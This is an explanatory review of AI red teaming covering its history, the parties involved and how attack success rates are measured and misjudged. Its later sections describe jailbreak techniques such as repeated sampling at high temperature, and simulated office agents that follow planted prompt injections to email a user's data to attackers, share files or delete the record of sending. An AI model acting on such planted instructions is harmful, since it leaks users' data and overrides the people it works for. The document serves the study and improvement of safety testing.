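# Success measures, disclosure and responsibility in AI red teaming

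## Red teaming, the parties involved and what counts as success

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find its flaws before other people do. Testers systematically try to make the system write text it should refuse to write, leak data, treat one group of users worse than another or, if it can operate other software, do something nobody authorized. Some red teams work inside the company that trained the model. Others are contractors, academics or members of the public at an organized event. The attacker is often an AI model.

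Companies and governments rely heavily on AI red teaming, but they have not settled how to tell whether an exercise worked, who should hear about the results and when, or which of the companies behind a product has to act on them.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators acted as attackers against classified systems and reported the weaknesses that needed repair. Imitating a realistic adversary remains central to the practice in computer security, and Sinha, Grimes and colleagues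 (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, call it the defining feature of red teaming.

The move to AI loosened that meaning. By October 2023, according to Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves* (2023), the term covered any programme that lets users try out a tool to see which prompts produce bad outputs. Sinha and colleagues want to tighten the meaning by returning AI red teaming to computer security, because attackers target the weakest part of a product, whether that is a model or ordinary software. Their opponents think AI systems are fundamentally different from other software and need their own disclosure centres and bug bounties. Sinha and colleagues themselves provide some of the best evidence for this opposing view. A small code change often closes a software flaw, but many well-known flaws in AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have studied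 images that fool image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress. The reply is that computer security also has permanent problems, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. Whichever side is right about the institutions, repair cannot be the general standard of success if some flaws cannot be repaired.

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) adopted the broad sense for the US government, defining AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the order, the work often takes place under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The flaws include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that such testing need not concern security or even be adversarial. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting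 through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 270 days to establish guidelines for developers' red-teaming tests.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, listed what the order's definition left open: which kinds of behaviour red teaming can catch, how to structure the work, who besides the developer should take part and with what resources, how to document and manage the results, and whether red teaming is enough on its own. The definition also includes no test of success, so a team that looked for a month and found nothing would meet it as fully as a team that found fifty flaws. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists it among 78 items and gives no substitute definition. Majumdar and colleagues, writing months after the revocation, still give a working definition that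 follows the order's almost phrase for phrase.

### Stages and parties

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides an AI product's life into six stages, starting with data collection, while Majumdar and colleagues divide it into seven, from inception to retirement. To describe who does what, it is enough to separate design, training, pre-release testing, integration, deployment and monitoring after release.

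A railway company's customer-service chatbot can involve four parties. The *developer* trained the underlying model and offers access to it. The *integrator*, a software firm, builds the chatbot on that model. The *deployer* is the railway, which puts the chatbot on its website. A *third-party evaluator* is a tester who is neither employed by the developer nor part of it, though the developer may pay for the testing. One company can hold several of these roles. The questions in the last column of the table are adapted from Majumdar and colleagues.

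| Stage | Main parties | The railway's chatbot | A question for a red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developer for the model; integrator and deployer for the product | The railway and the software firm decide what the chatbot may do, such as look up bookings | Does this job need AI, and what must the product never do? |
| Training | Developer, data workers, sometimes a separate supplier of computing power | The developer trains a general-purpose model, probably with no railway in mind | Could someone have planted malicious examples in the data? |
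| Pre-release testing | Developer, third-party evaluators | Testers attack the model on its own | Where are the limits of what the model will do? |
| Integration | Integrator | The software firm connects the model to a chat window, a content filter and the booking database | What goes wrong when the parts interact? |
| Deployment | Deployer, users | Passengers start asking about refunds | How does real use depart from what the designers assumed? |
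| Monitoring after release | Deployer, integrator, developer | The railway reads complaints; the developer updates the model | Would anyone notice a slow decline? |

The rows on testing and integration concern different objects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes an AI model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Testing the model alone can miss a flaw that comes from the database connection or overstate a danger that the content filter would have stopped. Feffer and colleagues describe a comment to NIST in which OpenAI said it red teams ChatGPT again when the interface changes, even if the underlying models stay the same.

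AI agents, products that act for their users, involve still more parties. According to Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues' *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers, deployers, cloud platform providers and the open-source community share responsibility for the risks of agents, and none of them can ensure alone that an agent is safe.

People often confuse flaws, findings and incidents, and the chatbot example shows how they differ. A *flaw* is a property of the system that can cause harm or break its stated rules, whether or not anyone has discovered it. The chatbot has a flaw if it will tell anyone who asks in a certain way when a named passenger is travelling. Giving worse refund advice to people who write poor English would also be a flaw, even though it isn't a security weakness. A *finding* is a documented result of red teaming or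 evaluation, such as a tester's record of the question, the answers and how reliably the question produced them. An *incident* occurs when a system causes harm or acts without authorization outside a contained test, for example when a stranger obtains a passenger's travel dates from the chatbot.

A flaw, a finding and an incident can each occur without the others. Testers miss many flaws, and an incident may be the first sign of one. A test that affects systems outside its test environment can itself be an incident. A finding also doesn't identify who should respond to it. The developer could train the model to be less likely to reveal other passengers' bookings, the software firm could restrict the database to the bookings of the logged-in passenger, and the railway could switch the feature off. Restricting the database looks like the cheapest and most reliable repair, but a third-party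 evaluator who tested only the model may not know that the software firm exists.

### Three purposes

People run red teaming exercises for different reasons, and an exercise that succeeds by one standard can fail badly by another.

Some exercises search for unknown flaws, and they succeed when the team finds one that is real, new and serious enough to matter. The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of this, since fifty variants of one trick still amount to one flaw. Feffer and colleagues describe testers with a time limit who kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. They would have recorded many successful attacks despite poor coverage. Coverage is also hard for an in-house team to judge. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) discusses the criticism that such teams are too uniform, insufficiently blinded, and inclined to favour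 the developer's categories of harm over ones that users would name.

Lists of known harms also become less useful over time. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of how organizations red team generative AI, reports that defence teams that knew the risk categories in advance often hardened their systems against exactly those patterns. One participant's red team was told to stop reusing known strategies. The hardening is good for the product, but it means that testing with the old list finds fewer problems. A search that finds nothing may therefore reflect a sound system, a weak team or an outdated list.

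Other exercises estimate how often a system fails. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that red teaming traditionally supplied qualitative information about weaknesses and now increasingly supplies numbers. The number is often an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge (a person, a rule or another model) scored as successful. As a measurement, an exercise that puts the failure rate at 2% is as successful as one that puts it at 60%, provided the figure holds for attacks beyond the ones the team tried. That requires a threat model, which is a statement of who attacks, with what goals, access and resources, and what counts as a successful attack.

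Searching for failures and measuring how often they occur require opposite habits. A good searcher drops whatever fails and pursues whatever works, so the failures she finds are a biased sample of almost any population. Someone estimating a failure rate has to keep following the sampling plan even when it becomes tedious.

An exercise can also exist to inform a decision to release a product, restrict it or repair it. It succeeds if the person deciding receives, in time, evidence that could have changed the decision. The decision doesn't have to change, because releasing the product unchanged is sometimes right, and Majumdar and colleagues accept that organizations need not address every risk their red teams identify. But they do insist on a process for tracking problems, ranking them, repairing them and checking that the repairs cause no new ones. Without it, they think, red teaming is only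 a performance. Much of that process is outside the testers' control. According to *Organization Matters*, red teamers in industry are seldom the only people who decide, so a team can do excellent work in an exercise that still fails to guide action. Conversely, an exercise that finds nothing new can still inform a decision, since a vivid demonstration of a flaw everybody already knew about may finally persuade a manager to delay a launch.

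### The 2024 survey

Feffer and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, studied what organizations were doing when they said they were red teaming. They searched for reports and news stories about recent exercises and analysed six: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's two on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They asked the same questions about each exercise, including how it defined red teaming and success, who did the testing, what resources they had, and what the results were. They also classified 104 research papers and read the public comments that NIST had received.

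The six exercises had little in common. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the companies reported red teaming for six or seven months before release. Some exercises had a specific target, such as risks to national security, but more had a loosely defined one, such as "harmful" behaviour.

In three of the six cases, the public could see specific examples of the behaviour testers uncovered. One of the three also came with a full dataset of 38,961 attacks. Where the work touched national security, the testers considered the details too sensitive to share without a disclosure procedure, which Anthropic was piloting. Nobody published complete costs. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what a report should contain or for reporting improvements afterwards, so outsiders often could not tell whether anyone had dealt with the problems.

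All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicting interests may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a model be withheld, and that external teams might recommend it but usually lack the power to impose it. This is plausible, but the six cases are weak evidence for it because they came from public reports and news coverage, which would probably not include a model that a company quietly dropped after a bad test. The finding about disclosure is better supported because it concerns what was public, which is what they examined.

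"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" reports that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But it describes using red teaming as a catch-all response to regulators' concerns as close to theatre.

Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call dissentive risks, which are harms whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that Feffer and colleagues thought everyone would reject, such as leaks of private information. So in most of this research, whether an attack succeeded depended partly on whose standards the judge applied.

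As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues proposed a bank of questions for organizers to answer. Before an exercise, the organizers should settle which version of the system they are testing and with which safeguards, what the threat model is, how much risk is acceptable, who belongs on the team and by what criteria they will judge the outcome. During the exercise, the questions cover the testers' time, computing power, instructions, access and tools, and whether these resemble a real adversary's. Afterwards, the organizers should say who may read the report and when, why they are withholding any details, what the work cost and whether it met the criteria set at the start. They should also say who will make the repairs and how anyone will know that the repairs worked. Feffer and colleagues offered the list as a starting point and left others to test it. The question about criteria may be the most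 useful, because a company that doesn't fix them in advance can run a search, find nothing and present the result as a measurement of safety.

Disclosure was still uneven two years later. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the instructions given to attackers in 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Some teams had published the instructions in full, some had withheld them to prevent misuse, and others reported red teaming without describing the instructions at all.

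To see whether the omission matters, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions, varied the harm each one named and how precisely it did so, and had the same AI attacker run 22,500 attacks on five models. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both produced higher success rates than descriptions in between. Success rates were also higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker, because the experimenters did not vary those features independently of the five original texts. It is also unknown whether human testers would react the same way. Still, these results suggest that two companies could report quite different failure rates for the same model because their unpublished instructions differed.

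## What an attack success rate can and cannot measure

Factors other than the model and the testers' instructions can also change an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, asked when a difference between two ASRs shows that one system is safer than another, or one attack stronger. Their position paper for NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, uses measurement theory, which social scientists developed for things nobody can observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. It concludes that many published comparisons don't support the claims based on them.

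A typical jailbreaking study starts from a list of plain requests that a model ought to refuse. The attack alters the request or the model's settings, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a success. Despite its name, the attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of goals the attacker met, with each request counting as one goal. An attacker who tries 50 wordings of a single request and gets an answer once has succeeded with 2% of the attacks and met 100% of the goals.

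### The number and the quantity behind it

Suppose a research team tests its new jailbreak on a system and gets an attack success rate of 65%, against 40% for an older method. The new jailbreak succeeded more often in that test, but calling it better is also a claim about requests the team never tried.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a drug trial in which 65% of patients on the new treatment survive for three years and 40% on the old one. The trial matters because of future patients. The survival rate among the participants is an *estimate*, and the rate in the whole population of patients is the *estimand*, the quantity the estimate is meant to approximate. The two can differ by chance, which is why researchers run significance tests. Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about systematic errors, because a larger sample does not remove them.

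An ASR has an estimand only if somebody has defined the population it refers to. They propose to do this with a probabilistic version of the threat model:

- The *success criterion* settles, for any request and response, whether the response is undesirable.
- The *distribution of goals* specifies which requests attackers make and how often they make each one.
- The *conditions* cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

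For the railway chatbot, the criterion might be that a response reveals another passenger's travel dates. The goals might be the requests that stalkers, debt collectors and curious colleagues would make, in realistic proportions. The conditions might allow 20 messages through the public chat window and no access to the model's internals. The estimand is then the probability that an attack under these conditions succeeds on a goal from this distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues call it the attack success probability and write it as α.

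No test measures α directly. A test uses a finite list of prompts to represent the distribution of goals and a judge to represent the criterion. If a company's usage policy sets the criterion, the correct judgment is the one an expert in that policy would make after reading the response, but the judge may be a program that looks for refusal phrases. The criterion itself may also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine one under which a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this criterion perfectly, but the resulting ASR would have no bearing on safety.

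They say that a comparison of two ASRs is meaningful if it meets two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two estimands are worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand.

### One try or many

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings controlling how the model generates text, without changing the request. They reported an attack success rate of 89% on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an established automated attack that optimizes text added to the request, reached 31% with the same judge.

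The two attacks had different numbers of attempts. GCG got one response per request. Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a separate scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the scoring model instead of the judge at this stage lowers the ASR only modestly. So the 89% roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often a single response succeeds. This is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

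Simple probability shows how much the extra chances matter. Suppose a request succeeds with probability p on each try, independently of the other tries. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, the chance of at least one success is about 98%, so a model that refuses a request 99 times in 100 would almost certainly count as broken on that request. This does not show that GCG is the stronger attack. A fairer comparison would have given GCG 392 chances as well, for instance by counting a success at any of 392 of the 500 steps in its search.

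The formula applies to one request at a time, and requests differ. The table shows four imaginary systems, each tested on 100 requests. All four have an ASR of 2% on a single try.

| How the successes are spread | Expected ASR, one try | Expected ASR, at least one success in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 64% |
| 50 requests succeed 4% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 44% |
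| 10 requests succeed 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 10% |
| 2 requests always succeed, the rest never | 2% | 2% |

The formula gives 64% because 1 − 0.98^50 is about 0.64. This is the highest success rate that 50 tries can produce when the average is 2%, because further tries add nothing once a request has succeeded. Putting an average ASR into the formula therefore tends to overstate what a persistent attacker can do. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, warn that averaging before applying the formula generally gives a different answer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) addresses this by treating the success probability as unknown and modelling its spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

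Which of the four systems is safest depends on the threat model. If attackers get one try at a random goal, all four systems are equally safe. If attackers can keep asking, the system with two fixed weaknesses looks far better, and its developer knows exactly what to repair. But that system is the worst of the four for anyone whom those two requests would hurt.

To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues reused Huang's 100 requests and collected 49 responses to each under every setting. One setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the attack success rate (ASR) on a single try stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the ASR for at least one success in 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed,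 but it gave a small chance to others that had practically none, and 49 tries can turn a small chance into a probable success. They concluded that repetition combined with randomness produces the high ASRs, and that the settings do little on their own. This conclusion fits the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat less well, because its single-try ASR rose more noticeably with temperature.

The same reasoning casts doubt on claims that elaborate jailbreaks work much better than plain requests. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They made about 50 tries at each goal with the jailbreaks, but only one with the baseline of plain requests. Chouldechova and colleagues made 50 tries with the plain requests too, on Llama 2 7B Chat, which was among the safest models in the original study. At a temperature of 2.0, the plain requests had an ASR of 83%. The best jailbreak in the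 original study had scored 88% on that model, with a margin of 4 points, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

The 83% figure is not very reliable. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu's, a classifier released by Huang's team, and only expected the two judges to agree in most cases. Nguyen and colleagues later used that classifier when they put 50 other plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. It counted 80% of the requests as broken, compared with 50% for a language model given stricter written instructions and about 42% in an informal check by hand. Some of the responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Such responses could easily be more common at a temperature of 2.0.

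So plain repetition may be a weaker attack than the 83% suggests. The objection to the original baseline still stands, because it concerns the experiment's design. A jailbreak given 50 tries has to beat the plain request given 50 tries, under the same judge, before researchers can credit the jailbreak's technique. Chouldechova and colleagues want every study of this type to include that comparison.

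Other differences between estimands are harder to spot. Some studies allow a different attack for each goal, while others pick the single attack that works best across all goals. Two well-known papers use the term "Top-1" differently, one for each of these methods. Some researchers tune an attack on the same requests they later test it on, which inflates the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and often found the definition of the ASR ambiguous and the code for calculating it missing. Nobody can recalculate an ASR afterwards unless the team logged its individual results in detail.

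Comparisons between types of harm have a similar weakness. If a model fails on 80% of requests about adult content and 40% of requests about crime, the requests about crime may have been harder to get past the model. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to setting a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. The comparison makes sense if both sets of requests reflect what users ask, because the two rates then describe how often the system fails in practice.

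### Test requests that break no rule

Two studies can try to estimate the same quantity and still measure it badly. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 test requests, ten for each of 16 categories taken from large providers' usage policies. Even without any jailbreak, the ASR on a single try was 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% for Vicuna 7B, and in some categories it reached 80% to 94%.

Either these models were very unsafe or something was wrong with the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One request under "Adult Content" asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the providers' policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading. They also compared the ten requests under "Political Activities" with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found one request that a model clearly could not comply with without breaking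 the policy, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly allowed.

Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were most successful for political requests, with an attack success rate above 80%, even though OpenAI explicitly bans political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues reject that conclusion as invalid measurement, because the requests did not represent the behaviour that the policy prohibits. Several began with "Can you", so a model could truthfully answer that it was able to help and still produce no campaign material. One asked for campaign emails and never mentioned politics.

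This criticism also applies to their own experiment. The 83% comes from the same 160 requests, so it is useful only for comparison with jailbreaks tested on the same list. It doesn't estimate how often Llama 2 will do something harmful if people keep asking.

Requests can be checked against a criterion only if the study has one. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness. Only five developed their own, and most of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge model. The review covered papers at major conferences that describe themselves as red teaming, so it probably missed many jailbreak studies and company reports. Still, readers of the 23 papers without a definition cannot know what would count as an error by the judge.

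Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same requests and the same judge is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparing attack success rates. If developers train the next version of a model on the test requests, the same test no longer measures the same thing. Different procedures can also measure the same thing. For example, a team that measures toxic speech in Canada needs one definition but different procedures for English and French.

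### Errors by the judge

Even with suitable requests and a clear criterion, the judge makes mistakes. Two numbers describe them. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of genuinely successful attacks that the judge marks as successes. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge also marks as successes. If α is the true success rate, the judge correctly counts a share TPR·α of all responses and wrongly counts a share FPR·(1 − α). For a test with one response per request, this gives

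expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

The expected ASR equals α if the judge is perfect. An imperfect judge can give two equally safe systems different scores if it classifies one system's responses less accurately than the other's.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which systems A and B both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On average, A scores 0.46 and B scores 0.60. Those figures imply that the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on A's responses, against 0.90 and 0.30 on B's. In 1,000 responses from each system, 500 are real successes. For A, the judge counts 380 of these and mistakes 80 failures for successes, giving a total of 460. For B, it counts 450 real successes and 150 failures, giving 600. A buyer who saw only the scores would choose A, although the difference comes entirely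 from the judge. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy would not have helped, since it was the same for both systems.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can rearrange the formula to get α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which again gives 0.5 for both systems. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with error rates estimated from a sample of responses that people have also labelled. The sample has to include responses from each system, because the error rates for A would give the wrong answer for B.

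The direction of the error depends on the true rate. With its error rates on system B, the judge would overstate any true rate below 0.75 and understate any above it. False positives distort the ASR most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks, wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes, and scores a system on which 1% of attacks truly succeed. The expected ASR is about 5.9%, and about five out of six of the counted successes are mistakes. As developers make models safer, judges need to become more accurate to keep the ASR meaningful.

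The more tries an attack makes, the more its measured success rate can gain from the judge's false positives, because each try gives the judge another chance to be wrong. In an illustration by Nguyen and colleagues, a judge with a false positive rate of 1% scores 50 failed responses to each request. If its errors are independent, it will count about 39.5% of the requests as successful attacks, although none succeeded. In one experiment in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), correcting for false positives moved the attack with the highest success rate to last place.

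Judges do make uneven errors of this kind. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, who developed the jailbreak that scored 88%, noted that their judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% and 36%. Errors can also vary between attacks, because some attacks confuse a model into producing nonsense, which judges may count as compliance.

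### What a rate can support

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what is being measured before comparing ASRs, for example as a threat model, and check that the estimands are comparable and support the intended claim. Complying with a test request should actually count as a successful attack under the stated criterion. Researchers should also report the judge's error rates separately for each system and type of attack, and correct for them where the rates differ substantially. This last recommendation probably takes the most work, because people have to read and label responses from every system in the comparison. It is also hard to skip, because the ASRs alone don't show whether systems A and B really differ.

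In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs accepts the criticism of ASR comparisons but thinks some readers go too far in concluding that safety tests are close to worthless. She argues that a test supports some claims and that one can calculate which. Her main case is a test with no failures.

A model that fails on a share p of requests has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing all of n independent requests. If it fails 1% of the time, it would pass all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a failure rate that high. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still pass them all 59% of the time. Passing all 520 gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.57%. That limit may be reassuring for rude answers, but it is much less so for help with a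 biological weapon.

Even this limited claim depends on the two conditions. The 0.57% applies to requests like those in the test, and it puts no limit on failures elsewhere without an assumption linking the test requests to actual use. The requests also have to be independent, but test sets often contain many variants of the same template. Kaur similarly argues that when experts adjust each attempt in light of the last one, a hundred attempts amount to one trial, and repeating the trial means starting from scratch. The results of skilled human testers are therefore hard to express as a rate, which is one reason to consider the hours they needed instead.

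Companies' reports often omit what a reader would need for such calculations. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports failures on four of 328 held-out requests. Anthropic collected five responses to each request, 1,640 in total, but counted failures by request, so readers cannot work out from the card the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials.

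An attack with a high ASR can still be a poor test of whether a model is unsafe. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the attack instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models and still 90% of unsafe ones, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, because the attack hardly distinguishes between the two kinds of model. These numbers are invented, and Kaur concedes that the success rate against acceptable models is difficult to estimate in practice. But an organization that picks its attacks by ASR alone could end up with a test that almost every model fails, including acceptable ones.

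Chouldechova and colleagues don't extend their argument to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, which needs no rate. If a tester gets the railway chatbot to reveal a stranger's travel dates, and can do it again while the software firm watches, she has shown that the flaw exists without estimating α or choosing a distribution of goals. She still needs a success criterion, because the firm may reply that the dates were already public.

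## Experiments on scoring, repeated attempts and severity

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much a judge's errors change a real score. They kept the attacks and the models' responses fixed and changed only the judge. The team, at Fujitsu Research of Europe, studied Garak, a widely used open-source scanner. A scanner is a program that sends prepared attacks to a model, judges each response and reports an ASR for each category of attack. About 82% of Garak's judges are simple rules, such as a search for familiar refusal phrases. Such a rule can count a refusal in unfamiliar words as a successful attack.

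### Changing only the judge

Erez and colleagues ran 25 attack categories three times on each of three models (Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini), producing about 23,000 responses. They set the temperature to zero to minimize variation between runs. A second judge, the language model Grok 4.1, then scored the same responses using general instructions on what counts as success.

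In 22 of the 25 categories, the two judges disagreed about more than 5% of the responses, the threshold for calling a category unstable. In six categories they disagreed about more than half. Disagreement was highest in the Misleading category, at 97%, compared with 1.3% in Continuation.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right, so Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. It had to work through several checks before giving a verdict, and it didn't see the other verdicts. Across the 22 unstable categories, Garak's own judges agreed with the reference on 72% of responses and Grok on 89%. Some of Garak's rules did much worse, matching the reference on 2% of responses in Misleading and 21% in the category on writing malware, compared with 94% and 95% for Grok.

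Erez and colleagues propose that a team run a second judge, find the categories where it disagrees with the original, compare both with an independent reference, and replace the original only where the second does better. Garak's rules, the original judges, beat Grok in four of the 22 categories. Agreement with the reference peaked at 89.9% after Grok replaced 17 of them and slipped to 89.3% when it replaced them all. Replacing only the few worst judges raised agreement to 81.9% and cost an extra 15 cents per scan, compared with $5.25 for replacing them all. A majority vote of three language models did slightly worse than Grok alone. In a category called Topic, neither Garak's rules nor Grok agreed with the reference even 60% of the time. Erez and colleagues suggest that such attacks may lack a clear success criterion and need rewriting or removal.

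They call these figures accuracy, but what they report is agreement with GPT-5.2, and two language models may share mistakes that a simple rule doesn't make. They compared GPT-5.2's labels with human labels on 200 responses and found 93% agreement. The paper's first author did the human labeling, so this is a fairly weak check. The finding that scores are unstable is better supported than the improvement from 72% to 89%, because showing that two judges disagree doesn't require reference labels.

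Erez and colleagues report that an ASR can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. They calculated this range from the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. An ASR would change by the full amount only if every disagreement went the same way, and in practice some would cancel out.

### Grading what an agent did

Even a flawless judge of this kind returns only yes or no, which loses a lot of information when the system under test is an agent that can send email and delete files. AgentDojo, a common test environment for agents, simulates an office with a mailbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. The user gives the agent an ordinary task, and an attacker plants an instruction, known as a prompt injection, in the material the agent reads while doing it. AgentDojo records whether the attacker's goal was met.

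*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a seven-level scale that grades each episode by the worst action the agent completed. The grade depends on whether the action can be undone, whether it reaches someone other than the user, and whether it grants new access.

| Level | What the agent did | Example in the simulated office |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful | Ignores the planted instruction and does the user's task |
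| L1 | Attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it | Tries to use a tool that a defence has removed |
| L2 | Completed a reversible action that affects only the user | Creates an unwanted draft |
| L3 | Completed an irreversible action that affects only the user | Deletes a file from a drive that keeps no old versions |
| L4 | Affected another party, an outside address or something shared | Emails text to the attacker |
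| L5 | Expanded somebody's access | Shares a file with the attacker, who can go on opening it |
| L6 | Completed a chain of harmful actions that escalates | Sends text to the attacker, then deletes the record of sending it |

Suppose two office assistants each encounter ten planted instructions and carry out four of them. The first creates four unwanted drafts, which its user can delete, and never gets beyond L2. The second shares four of its user's files with a stranger, reaching L5 each time. Both have an ASR of 40%, so a table of ASRs would show them as equally safe.

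To try out the scale, Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, ran 410 episodes with four models for less than $15. A program assigned the levels by checking whether each action served the attacker's stated goal, so that an email the user had asked for would not count as harm. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at L0 in every episode. Only GPT-4o mini, an outdated model and the oldest of the four, did anything harmful, so all of the experiment's evidence about severity comes from that model.

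One of the two defences, a filter that removes dangerous tools from the agent, cut the ASR of GPT-4o mini from 40% to 0%. But in one of the 55 filtered episodes, the agent still sent the attacker's message to an outside address, using a tool that the filter had left in place. AgentDojo checked for an email and found none, so it counted the episode as a successful defence. The severity program detected the leak because it searched every kind of action for the attacker's address. This episode shows that the 0% was wrong, but one case is too few to estimate reliably how often such leaks would occur.

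The other defence, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. It lowered the ASR from 48% to 40%, while the number of episodes at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the episodes the defence failed to stop became more dangerous. This conclusion is too strong, because there were 50 episodes with the defence and 50 without, and chance could easily produce a difference of two. The number of episodes at L4 or above fell from 31 to 27.

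The same data contain a larger discrepancy that the paper doesn't discuss. Without any defence, GPT-4o mini reached L3 or higher in 35 of 50 episodes, but AgentDojo counted only 24 successful attacks. So in at least 11 episodes the agent did some harm without meeting AgentDojo's definition of success. A likely reason is that some of the attacker's goals had two parts. An agent that sends out a document but fails to delete the record hasn't finished the attacker's task, even though the user has lost control of the document.

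Owiredu-Ashley also asked three language models to grade 188 of the episodes from a plain description of the agent's actions. Their grades matched the program's in 86% to 97% of cases. The task was easier than the seven levels suggest, because half of the episodes were L0 and 79 of the 94 harmful ones were L4. All three judges graded each of the three L6 chains as L4, which Owiredu-Ashley treats as a blind spot. The scale may be partly at fault, because L6 requires severity to rise from step to step, but in the paper's list of tools, emailing an outsider is L4 and deleting an email is L3, so severity falls. The judges also had instructions to grade the single worst outcome, which in these chains was the email.

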